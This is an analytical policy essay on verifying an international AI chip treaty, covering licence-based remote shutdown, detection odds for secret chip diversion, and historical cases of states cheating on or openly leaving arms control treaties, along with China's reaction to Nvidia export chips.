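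Monitoring licence renewals is a strong safeguard against a sudden mass removal. If 20,000 chips stopped renewing their licences in the same week, the other members would demand an explanation long before the state could use the chips elsewhere. Gradual removal would be harder to detect, because chips also stop renewing when they break down or lose power. Parshall estimates that every 16 chips need about one hands-on repair a year. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would need about 6,250 repairs a year, or 17 a day.

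Most repairs would end with the chips running again, but a government could falsely report that some had failed for good, burned in a fire or disappeared in transit. If it wrote off 3 per cent of its 100,000 chips in a year, it would have 3,000 hidden chips. If it could run them without licences, they could complete a training run at the draft treaty's limit in about four days.

Falsely reporting losses would be a very slow way to replace a whole stock of chips. At 3 per cent a year, a state would need almost 27 years to remove 80 per cent of its chips, and the first ones removed would be obsolete long before then. A larger annual loss would be hard to explain. Missing chips are therefore a more serious problem for an agreement that must prevent even small violations than for one that mainly has to prevent a state from preparing to race.

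Members could also demand proof that a chip no longer works. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. Baker proposes having inspectors watch the destruction, or storing discarded chips until they are obsolete. A government would then have to hand over the remains of every chip it reported as broken, and only thefts, fires and losses in transit would still be hard to check. Members could agree in advance how many unexplained losses would count as a breach.

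### What chip smuggling shows

The alarm covers only chips that have controls. For ordinary chips, the closest evidence comes from American export restrictions. Aarne and Petrie observe that widespread smuggling replaced legal workarounds after the United States tightened the restrictions in October 2023.

On 8 December 2026, the US Justice Department announced charges against a Chinese national accused of using front companies to ship servers with Nvidia chips to China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the scheme used replica servers to pass American inspections after the real ones had left. If they are right, inspectors checked for the servers but did not discover the diversion until the chips were out of reach.

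The case has not been proved in court. Prosecutions are also weak evidence of how long a typical diversion goes unnoticed, because investigators can date only the schemes they uncover, and the record leaves out those that have lasted longest. Koopmanschap and Barten find that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner, so many diversions could remain undiscovered.

Treaty members would watch chips much more closely than export officials do now. They could track every chip from the factory to its data centre, station inspectors in the country that received it, and require each chip to identify itself with a secret cryptographic key, which a replica server would not have. But export officials mostly face private smugglers, who have to avoid customs officers and the police, whereas a government secretly preparing to leave the treaty could order both to help.

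### Tips and challenge inspections

Investigators rarely find secret facilities by searching at random. Baker found that in three of the four states where the International Atomic Energy Agency had investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear sites, tips from national intelligence agencies were the main reason for the investigation. Human sources may matter even more for AI, because AI chips have no obvious equivalent to the distinctive particles that uranium enrichment releases, which inspectors can detect from some distance.

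Scher and colleagues propose combining intelligence work with mandatory reporting, monitoring of electricity use and protection for whistleblowers. A secret project creates many potential informants. Parshall estimates that 130 small sites would keep at least one or two technicians busy full time, and electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice the equipment. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to watch for AI researchers whose behaviour suddenly changes. Whistleblowing would be less reliable in a country that could imprison informants or threaten their families.

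A tip alone seldom justifies a shutdown, so someone has to check it. Challenge inspections let other members demand access to a suspected site at short notice, but their value depends on how much evidence members need before demanding one. Under its basic agreements, the International Atomic Energy Agency may conduct "special inspections" of undeclared sites. Baker reports that these are rare because governments consider them appropriate only when there is already credible evidence of a violation. Many states have since accepted an Additional Protocol, which makes it politically much easier to investigate a suspected site.

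Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, although the weaker systems before them repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. This supports the view that determined inspectors can catch large secret programmes. But all the strongest systems developed from weaker ones, and an AI agreement might have to work well from its first year.

### How small chances add up

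The chance that any of these methods would succeed against a state hiding AI chips is unknown, but we can work out how good they would need to be. If the other states have a chance *p* of discovering the preparations in any given month, their chance of doing so within *n* months is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

In the worked example, with an 80 per cent chance of shutdown, secret exit stops being worthwhile when the total chance of detection reaches about 18 per cent. The last column of this table shows how long that would take.

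| Monthly chance of discovery | Within 6 months | Within 12 months | Within 24 months | Time to reach 18% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3% | 6% | 11% | 39 months |
| 1% | 6% | 11% | 21% | 19 months |
| 2% | 11% | 22% | 38% | 10 months |
| 5% | 26% | 46% | 71% | 4 months |

If the preparations take a year, raising the monthly chance of detection from 1 to 2 per cent raises the total chance from about 11 to about 22 per cent, which is enough to make the state stay in the treaty instead of cheating. No inspectorate could measure its own detection rate accurately enough to tell whether it was high enough to deter cheating. The government would also have to guess the rate, and an overconfident one might cheat when an accurate estimate would have deterred it.

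Under a similar rule from Parshall, a rational state cheats only if its chance of being caught is below the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. In the worked example, an undetected exit is worth 34 points after allowing for the likely loss of the state's remaining controlled chips, and detection carries a penalty of 130 points, so Parshall's rule would put the limit at 21 per cent. Including the burden of concealment, which the rule leaves out, lowers the limit to 18 per cent.

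Discovery also has to come early enough for the other members to act. Suppose they need three months to confirm a tip, agree that it shows a breach and respond. In a project that takes a year, only discoveries in the first nine months would then be useful. If the chance of discovery is 2 per cent a month, the delay alone lowers the chance of discovery in time from 22 to 17 per cent, which makes secret exit slightly better than staying.

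If the cheater could replace its chips in six months without making the project easier to notice, a 2 per cent monthly chance of detection would no longer deter it. Parshall's figures suggest that replacing them this way would be difficult.

### Monitoring that reveals too much

Members could raise the monthly chance of detection by inspecting more places with less warning. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states often refuse such inspections. In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches for signs of it. Monitoring has to be close enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the watching state would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. Inspectors might learn where a rival's defences are weak, for example, or recruit spies. If any monitoring close enough to deter cheating would also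 reveal too much, no agreement is possible.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several failed attempts at arms control. Iraq had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq feared the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers were able to limit the construction of large warships because each could count the others' ships through espionage, without sending inspectors.

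AI chips look more like the difficult cases. In Coe and Vaynman's account, a weapon needs closer inspection if it is small or resembles civilian goods, and inspections are riskier if it is kept near other secrets. Chips are small, most of their uses are civilian, and the data centres that house them might also hold military software or a company's most valuable models. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this theory to AI and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but that an agreement limited to superintelligence could work even if states had to accept an imperfect balance between transparency and security.

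Baker is more optimistic, provided that researchers develop ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them. Nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. Telling a rival where the data centres are might be no worse. But inspectors would also need access to places where a state says it has no chips, and these might include military bases.

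A remote shutdown system would probably make secret removal or replacement of chips harder to notice in time. Rivals could use the register that helps inspectors find missing chips to choose which sites to sabotage, and they could use the switch to disable the chips without an attack. A government worried about this might accept fewer inspections than it would under an agreement without a switch. The worked example treats the chances of shutdown and detection as independent, but a stronger switch could lower the chance of detection and so make secret exit more attractive.

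Coe and Vaynman also compare secret cheating with open defection, in which a state expels inspectors before it begins to arm. Open defection brings an immediate response, but it denies the other side the chance to strike with the benefit of close monitoring. Expelling inspectors would protect a state much less if its chips depended on licences from its rivals, who could still shut the chips down from abroad by letting the licences expire. A shutdown switch would therefore remove one of the few advantages that open defection has over secret cheating.

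### Could discovery replace the lost notice?

A state that withdraws openly under the draft treaty gives the others twelve months' warning. If it prepares in secret for twelve months instead, the others are warned only if they discover the preparations, and how much warning they get depends on when they discover them.

With a 2 per cent monthly chance of discovery, the others would get no warning in 78 per cent of cases. Averaged over all cases, they would get about 1.2 months' warning before the preparations were complete. Even a 20 per cent monthly chance, which would almost certainly expose the project within the year, would give an average of only 7.3 months. The monthly chance would have to be about 8 per cent for the average to match the four months' notice that Finke recommends, and the others would still get no warning in more than a third of cases.

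Detection good enough to deter a secret exit may therefore be far too weak to replace formal notice. In the worked example, a 22 per cent chance of being caught is enough to keep a government in the treaty. But if it cheats anyway, because it values leaving more than the others realise or thinks their inspectors are incompetent, it will probably finish before they notice. Formal notice is also unambiguous, whereas the first sign of cheating may be a strange electricity reading or a rumour about a warehouse, and the members could spend much of their remaining time arguing about what it means.

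Secret removal is easier to detect when the chips come from declared sites. If inspectors checked a fresh random sample of 300 chips every month, a state that removed 1,000 from a data centre of 100,000 would have a 95 per cent chance of being exposed at the next inspection. The other parties would then learn of its plans almost as early as if it had given notice of withdrawal. They would have much less chance of finding chips that the state had hidden before it joined, since no registered chips would be missing and there might be no new purchases or construction to detect.

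## What states have done when they wanted out of arms control treaties

Several governments have wanted to escape arms control treaties, and their choices give some idea of when states withdraw openly and when they cheat in secret. No government has yet faced that choice while its rivals could switch off its equipment. Governments seldom admit when secret work began, so the periods in the last column could be wrong by a year or more.

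| State and treaty | What the state did | Notice it gave | Time before others discovered the secret work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, INF Treaty | Cheated while a member, according to the United States | None | About 8 years |
| Iraq, NPT | Cheated while a member | None | About 9 years |
| North Korea, NPT | Prepared in secret, then left | 3 months in 1993, suspended with a day to go; 1 day in 2003 | About 3 years for plutonium, 5 for uranium |
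| United States, ABM Treaty | Left openly | 6 months | No secret breach known |
| Japan, Washington Naval Treaty | Left openly, after some cheating on ship sizes | 2 years | Unclear |

### Russia cheated on a treaty it could have left

Russia complained about the INF Treaty for years before the United States accused it of a breach. The treaty banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but left other countries free to build them. In a speech in Munich on 10 February 2007, President Vladimir Putin named six countries that had such missiles, including Iran, Pakistan and North Korea. Days later the chief of the Russian general staff said Russia might leave the treaty. That October, Russia and the United States jointly invited all other countries to accept the same ban, without success.

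Russia could have left the INF Treaty on six months' notice, but by the American account it secretly developed a banned missile, the 9M729. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said in a briefing on 30 November 2018 that the covert work had probably begun by the mid-2000s. Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. By combining the two kinds of test, Russia developed a mobile ground-launched missile with a prohibited range. Coats thought Russia had expected tests of similar but lawful missiles at the same site to disguise the violation.

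American diplomats raised the 9M729 missile with Russia in May 2013, and the State Department publicly announced a violation in July 2014. Russia denied it. After American officials publicly identified the missile in late 2017, Russia acknowledged that it existed but put its range at 480 kilometres. On 23 January 2019, Russia showed a launcher and missile container to journalists and foreign military attachés. American officials stayed away because a display can't prove how far a missile flies. Russia also made accusations, chiefly that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

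Russia faced only a small penalty for more than four years after the public finding. The United States called meetings of the treaty's commission and, in December 2017, restricted exports to two Russian companies involved with the missile. The United States, which had accused Russia of cheating, gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019 and was the only party to use the exit clause.

Russia has not published its reasons for staying in the INF Treaty. Most likely, it expected that open withdrawal would free the United States from the treaty too, and that Russia would be blamed for a new missile race in Europe. By cheating instead, Russia kept the United States bound for about a decade longer. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres.

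The worked example counts what a state gains from its own freedom but not what it gains from its rivals' continued restraint. Including that second gain would make secret exit more attractive even if nobody could shut down the state's chips, and locks on the rivals' chips would make the gain last longer.

### Iraq stayed in the NPT and built in secret

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and never gave notice of withdrawal. On 7 June 1981, Israel bombed its Osirak research reactor, which was subject to international inspection. Over the next decade Iraq secretly tried to enrich uranium, mainly using large electromagnets to separate the uranium that can fuel a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected the declared nuclear material at the Tuwaitha research centre while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings on the same site.

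After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that was under international inspection. It hoped to have one bomb by April 1991, but coalition bombing that January ended the attempt. UN Security Council Resolution 687 of 3 April 1991 required Iraq to declare its nuclear material and facilities. Iraq at first admitted nothing important. In late June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying its uranium enrichment electromagnets away from a military site, and on 7 July Iraq acknowledged the enrichment work. It kept the crash programme hidden until August 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

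Lawful withdrawal would have taken three months, so it would hardly have slowed Iraq down. But giving notice would have alarmed the foreign companies selling it equipment and might have provoked another attack. For most of the 1980s, membership gave Iraq respectability, and in exchange Iraq had to accept inspections only of what it had declared.

Iraq may also be the closest historical match for the argument that a threat to disable equipment pushes a state to work in secret. Drawing on Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Israel's 1981 bombing of the reactor turned a hesitant effort into a determined secret weapons programme. But Iraq had not announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty when the attack came. Its reaction is therefore more like that of a member hiding chips in case of an unprovoked shutdown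 than that of a state afraid to give notice of withdrawal.

### North Korea left after others discovered its preparations

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 but did not bring its inspection agreement into force until April 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, in 1990. Within months, the IAEA's analysis of samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over about three years. In February 1993, the agency demanded a special inspection of two sites where it suspected North Korea had hidden nuclear waste.

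On 12 March 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, complaining of American and South Korean military exercises and of bias at the International Atomic Energy Agency. The withdrawal would have taken effect on 12 June, but on 11 June, after talks with the United States in New York, North Korea suspended it for "as long as it considers necessary".

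North Korea won concessions after giving notice that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994, it froze its plutonium facilities in return for a promise of two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. It later began a secret programme to enrich uranium, using technology from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. American officials confronted North Korea about the programme in October 2002. The United States and its partners then stopped the oil shipments, and in December North Korea expelled the inspectors.

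On 10 January 2003, North Korea declared an "automatic and immediate" withdrawal from the NPT, effective the next day. It reasoned that all but one day of the notice period had passed before it suspended its withdrawal in 1993. The law does not clearly support this reasoning. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal but does not mention pausing one. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, notes that South Africa and the Gambia revoked their notices after announcing that they would leave the International Criminal Court. If North Korea's suspension revoked its notice, it needed to wait another three months, until April 2003. The other NPT members never formally settled the question.

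An AI agreement could have the same gap. The state that sent its letter on 1 March could suspend its notice on the last day of February the following year, remain a member, and then leave overnight whenever it liked. Negotiators could close the gap by making any suspension cancel the notice, so that a state that later decided to leave would have to wait another twelve months.

North Korea's one-day notice in 2003 gave other states almost no warning, but they still had some time because it needed to extract plutonium from about 8,000 used fuel rods, which had been in storage under IAEA monitoring. On the day it withdrew, North Korea claimed that it did not intend to make nuclear weapons. It announced in February 2005 that it had them, and it tested one on 9 October 2006, three years and nine months after leaving. A state with a large data centre full of freed chips might need only days to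 train a forbidden model.

By then, North Korea probably did not expect open withdrawal to do it much harm. It had already lost the oil, and it had warned that it would treat UN sanctions as a declaration of war. China, its main trading partner, could veto sanctions in the Security Council. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, when North Korea tested missiles and then a nuclear bomb.

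North Korea made both of its withdrawal announcements after others had discovered something it was hiding. Until then, secrecy had served it better than giving notice. Once it had less to hide, withdrawal offered a way to escape the inspectors and put pressure on the United States. Detection can therefore lead a state that is cheating secretly to withdraw openly, though other states then get their warning from the inspectors rather than from the withdrawal notice.

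### The United States left the ABM Treaty openly

On 13 December 2001, President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which barred it and the Soviet Union, later Russia, from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. In practice, Russia had much more than six months' warning, because a 1999 law had made it American policy to deploy a national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed, and Bush had called for moving beyond the treaty in a speech on 1 May 2001.

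The Pentagon mostly waited until the United States had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty before starting work that the treaty might prohibit. In October 2001, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld announced that the Pentagon had postponed several missile-tracking tests because they might have violated the treaty. It began building interceptor silos in Alaska on 15 June 2002, two days after the withdrawal took effect.

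The Bush administration had discussed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty with Russia for months and had good reason to think that leaving it would do the United States little harm. On the day the United States announced its withdrawal, Putin called the decision a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security. The two presidents signed a new treaty limiting nuclear warheads on 24 May 2002, before the notice period ended. On 14 June, Russia renounced START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never entered into force.

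Withdrawing from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty may have done the United States more harm in the long run. On 1 March 2018, Putin presented several new nuclear weapons and described them as a response to the American withdrawal. But Russia had no way to stop the missile defense construction in Alaska, so the United States lost nothing by announcing its withdrawal six months in advance.

The Soviet Union had earlier cheated on the same treaty. In 1983, American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, far from the borders where the treaty allowed early-warning radars. The Soviet government insisted that it was for tracking objects in space, until Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted the breach in October 1989. The Soviet Union could have left the treaty on the same six months' notice, but it wanted one forbidden radar while keeping the limits on American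 defences.

### Japan gave two years' notice and prepared during it

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five it allowed Britain and the United States each. The treaty was to run until at least the end of 1936, and any party could end it then by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. Under the treaty's terms, notice from one party ended the agreement for all of them.

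Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio. They knew that the United States could build more ships, but they hoped to compensate with a few battleships more powerful than any American one. In October 1934, two months before Japan gave notice, the naval staff asked for a design with 18-inch guns. The treaty limited battleships to 16-inch guns and 35,000 tons but did not forbid designing larger ones. Japan began building the *Yamato*, which displaced more than 60,000 tons, on 4 November 1937, ten months after the treaty expired.

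Several Japanese heavy cruisers exceeded the treaty's 10,000-ton limit. Japan also exploited the rules, without clearly breaking them, by building submarine support ships that its yards could later convert into aircraft carriers. It therefore combined open withdrawal with some secret cheating, but it waited until the treaty no longer applied before taking the step that would have been its largest and most visible violation.

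Japan's rivals used the two years before the old treaty expired to prepare. In March 1936, Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty that limited battleship guns to 14 inches, or 16 if Japan refused the lower limit. Japan refused, and the United States put 16-inch guns on its next battleships. Britain began building two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the old treaty expired.

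Japan's notice gave the other parties the date it would be free to build, without revealing what it would build. In February 1938, Japan refused to say whether it was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons, and American intelligence underestimated the *Yamato*'s guns for most of the Second World War. A state leaving an AI agreement could similarly spend its notice period planning training runs and ordering equipment to use once its obligations ended. The other members might badly misjudge what it would do next, even though they knew the date.

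### Iran has threatened to leave but remains a member

In late 2026, Iran was still deciding whether to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and was not fully complying with it. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. It later let inspectors visit some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but kept them out of the bombed ones and stopped providing updated reports on its nuclear material, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's ambassador to the agency said the strikes had made safe access impossible.

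On 9 September 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council, the first such report in 20 years (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The Arms Control Association thinks the Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China opposed the resolution and both have vetoes. Iran has openly kept inspectors out, so the other members know they are losing information but not what has happened to the nuclear material.

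Iranian officials have used withdrawal mainly as a threat. A second war began on 28 February 2026, when Israel and the United States attacked Tehran and other cities. On 18 June, Iran and the United States agreed to negotiate a final settlement within 60 days, but they missed the deadline. In September, Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said the decision on withdrawing from the NPT would depend on American behaviour, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026) reported on 1 November that Rezaei had said Iran could withdraw if it was attacked again.

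The idea predates the war. *Is Iran Planning to Withdraw From the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, describes a new book by the former Iranian diplomat Hossein Mousavian. By Mousavian's account, Foreign Minister Javad Zarif said in April 2019 that Iran should suspend its NPT commitments while opening direct talks with President Donald Trump. North Korea had used its 1993 withdrawal notice in much the same way.

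In September 2026, a member of Iran's parliament submitted an urgent proposal to withdraw from the NPT. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, who sits on the parliament's national security committee, replied publicly that Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon. He warned that even debating withdrawal could harm Iran further, and that announcing it could distance China and Russia, according to Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026).

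This is very close to the argument against a shutdown threat. But Ardestani is only one lawmaker, and an Egyptian news site reported his remarks second-hand. According to the same report, he also said that senior officials had ruled out withdrawal. The consequences he named were diplomatic and political, and he did not say that other countries would disable anything.

By late November, Iran's government had still not decided whether to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its foreign ministry spokesman said on 23 November that Iran remained a party and was committed to its obligations, as Mamaev (2026) reported in *Иран пока не решил, выходить ли из Договора о нераспространении ядерного оружия*. The head of the parliament's national security committee said lawmakers could quickly pass a withdrawal law once the leadership decided, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026).

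NPT membership did not protect Iran from attack, as Rezaei pointed out in August. That reduces the value of staying in the treaty, but it does not make open withdrawal safe. If giving notice would provoke another bombing, Iran has a strong reason to hide any weapons work first, because it would be exposed to attack throughout the three-month notice period.

### What withdrawal costs on average

Few states have left arms control treaties, and individual cases can mislead. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* covers a broader range of multilateral treaties, registered with the United Nations from 1945 to 2010. States ratified these treaties 74,255 times and left them unilaterally 572 times, or about once for every 130 ratifications.

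Schmidt studied whether other states become less willing to make agreements with a state that has left a treaty. The study compared the treaty's remaining members, which had lost a partner, with non-members, which had not. If the members' ratifications of agreements with the departing state fell relative to the non-members', the withdrawal itself was probably responsible. Comparing only the years before and after withdrawal would not have been enough, because a new government might leave a treaty and lose interest in cooperation for the same reasons.

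In the seven years after a state left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with it than they otherwise would have. Non-members showed no similar reaction, which counts against the theory that withdrawal gives a state a general reputation for unreliability. Schmidt argues that the damage comes from the members' own experience of the departing state breaking a commitment they shared.

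The effect was larger when the withdrawal attracted more public attention. Leaving a human rights or environmental treaty affected only later agreements on the same subject, but leaving a security or economic treaty also reduced cooperation on other subjects. Leaving an AI agreement would probably have this wider effect too, because the remaining members would face direct risks from the state that left. Advance notice gives other members time to prepare, but they may still resent the withdrawal. When France left the NATO agreement on the status of allied forces in 1966, its allies had known of its intentions, but they were still angry and tried to punish it.

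A loss of 7.9 per cent would not deter a government that expected to gain a decisive lead in AI. But that figure is an average across all kinds of treaties, most of which matter far less than a ban on superintelligence would. The sample also excludes bilateral treaties, such as the ABM Treaty, and everything before 1945, including Japan's exit.

Schmidt analysed only the first unilateral exit from each treaty, 222 of the 572 exits, because earlier research had found that one departure makes others more likely. The other 350 suggest that states often leave a treaty that another state has already left. Some of these treaties were probably obsolete, so this is weak evidence that one withdrawal from an AI agreement would lead many other states to withdraw.

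Nobody seems to have used the same measure to compare the harm from leaving a treaty with the harm from breaching it. Schmidt found that scholars had barely studied how leaving affects cooperation. Breaches are harder to count than withdrawals because the UN keeps a public register of ratifications and withdrawals but not of violations. Helfer compares leaving with breaching but doesn't estimate the harm from either.

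The cases above do not show that breaching a treaty reliably brings worse consequences than leaving it openly. Russia faced only minor penalties for years after the United States found it in breach. Iraq faced severe ones, but it had also invaded Kuwait and lost a war. Among the states that withdrew openly, the United States faced few immediate consequences for leaving the ABM Treaty, and North Korea faced no UN sanctions until it started testing weapons.

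Leaving can even help a state avoid punishment. Helfer notes that Germany, Italy and Japan withdrew from the League of Nations in the 1930s and so escaped even the mild sanctions the League had tried to impose. A shutdown threat would still apply after a state withdrew, because the state would still have the controlled chips.

### How far these cases apply to AI chips

Russia and the Soviet Union apparently cheated in secret to keep the United States bound by the treaties, and Iraq did so to get foreign equipment and avoid attack. None of them faced a remote shutdown, and most of the secret cheating in these cases had nothing to do with a penalty for giving notice. Even if an agreement made open withdrawal completely safe, some members would still have reasons to cheat, so it would still need good detection and a penalty for breach.

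The open departures fit the claim that states give notice when they have little to lose by leaving. The United States had little to fear from Russia in 2001, and Japan thought it could afford a naval race. But both were also powerful, and a powerful state may leave openly under almost any rules. Russia was powerful too and chose to cheat, which complicates that explanation. There are too few cases to separate the effect of having little to lose from the effects of power, the type of weapon and the benefit of keeping a rival bound by the treaty.

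The historical record omits cheating that was never discovered. Iraq's enrichment programme was discovered only because Iraq lost a war and had to accept unusually intrusive inspections. The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, and Western governments learned its true scale only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. Other violations may have ended without anyone noticing, and those would most encourage a government considering secret cheating.

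The discovered programmes still allow a rough estimate of the detection rate. Russia's missile, Iraq's enrichment work, and North Korea's plutonium and uranium programmes ran for about 25 years in total before others discovered them. Four discoveries in 300 months is a rate of about 1.3 per cent a month, which would give a government that prepared for a year about a 15 per cent chance of being caught. In the worked example with an 80 per cent chance of shutdown, deterring secret exit requires about an 18 per cent chance of being caught.

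The historical rate of discovery is probably too high, because any programme that nobody found would add months to the total without adding a discovery. But it could be too low for an AI agreement, which could include a register of every chip and a daily signal from each one. Inspectors in Iraq had no register of every centrifuge part and no daily signal from each machine. The rate might be most useful as a warning about hidden stocks of chips that no register covers, since inspectors looking for those would be in much the same position as the inspectors at Tuwaitha.

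The largest difference is that a rival could shut down AI chips by refusing to sign a renewal of their operating licence, whereas no rival could disable American interceptors, Japanese battleships or Russian missiles that way. To stop Iraq's reactor, Israel had to send aircraft, accept international condemnation and risk a war. Refusing to renew a licence would be far easier, so a government might fear it more than the Bush administration feared anything Russia could do in 2001. If Russia could have halted the American missile defence programme on the day it received notice of withdrawal, the United States might have delayed the announcement until it had removed that power, or never accepted such a treaty.

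## How states have responded when another power could cut off their technology

No arms control treaty has let one member switch off another's weapons, but several governments have recently worried that the United States could disable or withhold technology they depend on. They have mostly been open about looking for replacements. But none of them had promised to keep using the American product, so they had little reason to hide the search.

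### China's questions about the H20

The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with American limits on exports to China. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and lifted the block in July. Between those decisions, two members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, a chip-tracking bill, according to Tang (2025) in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*. The administration's AI plan, published that July, also proposed looking into ways to verify where advanced chips are.

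On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned that some foreign chips and devices might contain deliberate backdoors through which their makers could control them. It suggested that people in sensitive posts could use Chinese chips and operating systems. Ten days later, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the security risks of its H20 chip and submit supporting material.

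In its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator mentioned the American calls for tracking and said unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The statement gave no evidence that the H20 contained such technology. A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, and the regulator did not announce a formal security review.

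Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control. In a later post, it compared a hardware kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Beijing feared much the same thing. Nvidia's denial could not settle the matter because a buyer can't easily check a chip with tens of billions of transistors for hidden functions.

The warning, the summons and the denial are all on the public record. The remote shutdown function is still only a suspicion.

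In August 2025, Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had since sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government or national security work. Bloomberg's sources asked not to be named because the information was sensitive. So China's desire to move sensitive users to domestic chips was public, but its instructions to particular companies came out only through leaks.

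China had been more open in May 2023, when the same regulator announced that the American memory chip maker Micron had failed a cybersecurity review. According to Geopolitechs, some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products from their supply chains.

### From the H20 to the H200

In January 2026, the United States began considering licences to sell China the H200, a chip with an estimated six times the power of the H20. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports that some researchers thought China could buy almost a million of them, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories were expected to make that year. If China's government had wanted only computing power, it would have bought as many as it could.

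Beijing rationed foreign AI chips. Tang and Tran cite reports that it approved some imports only if the buyer also bought a minimum share of Chinese chips, under a "70:30" ratio, and that it cautioned firms against foreign chips unless they were strictly necessary. By early November, about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in Hong Kong without approval to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Officials were reportedly willing to allow limited numbers for training AI models but wanted firms to run their models on Chinese chips where possible.

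On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The day before, the United States had issued rules barring advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported.

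Fear of a remote off-switch does not fully explain Beijing's response. The researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. The United States had also shown in April 2025 that it could stop deliveries without disabling any installed chips. Nobody outside the Chinese government can say how many of the chips in Hong Kong would have crossed the border if Beijing had been certain that they had no off-switch.

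Chinese companies were much less keen to give up American hardware. AsiaOne reported that the mainland price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia product that American rules allow. Replacing hardware on this scale is slow and expensive even when a government can organise it openly.

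The secret part of China's chip trade mostly serves to obtain American chips. Smugglers hide their shipments to evade American export controls, and some H200s have reached the mainland through intermediaries while Beijing withholds approval for large shipments. Replacing American chips with Chinese ones is legal in both countries, and Beijing publicly encourages it. This fits the idea that people hide transactions the law forbids, though it is only one case.

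Some of what was originally suspected may soon become American law. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for covered chips sent abroad. The possible mechanisms include regular on-site audits and location signals, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). These would make it possible to track chips, but not to shut them down.

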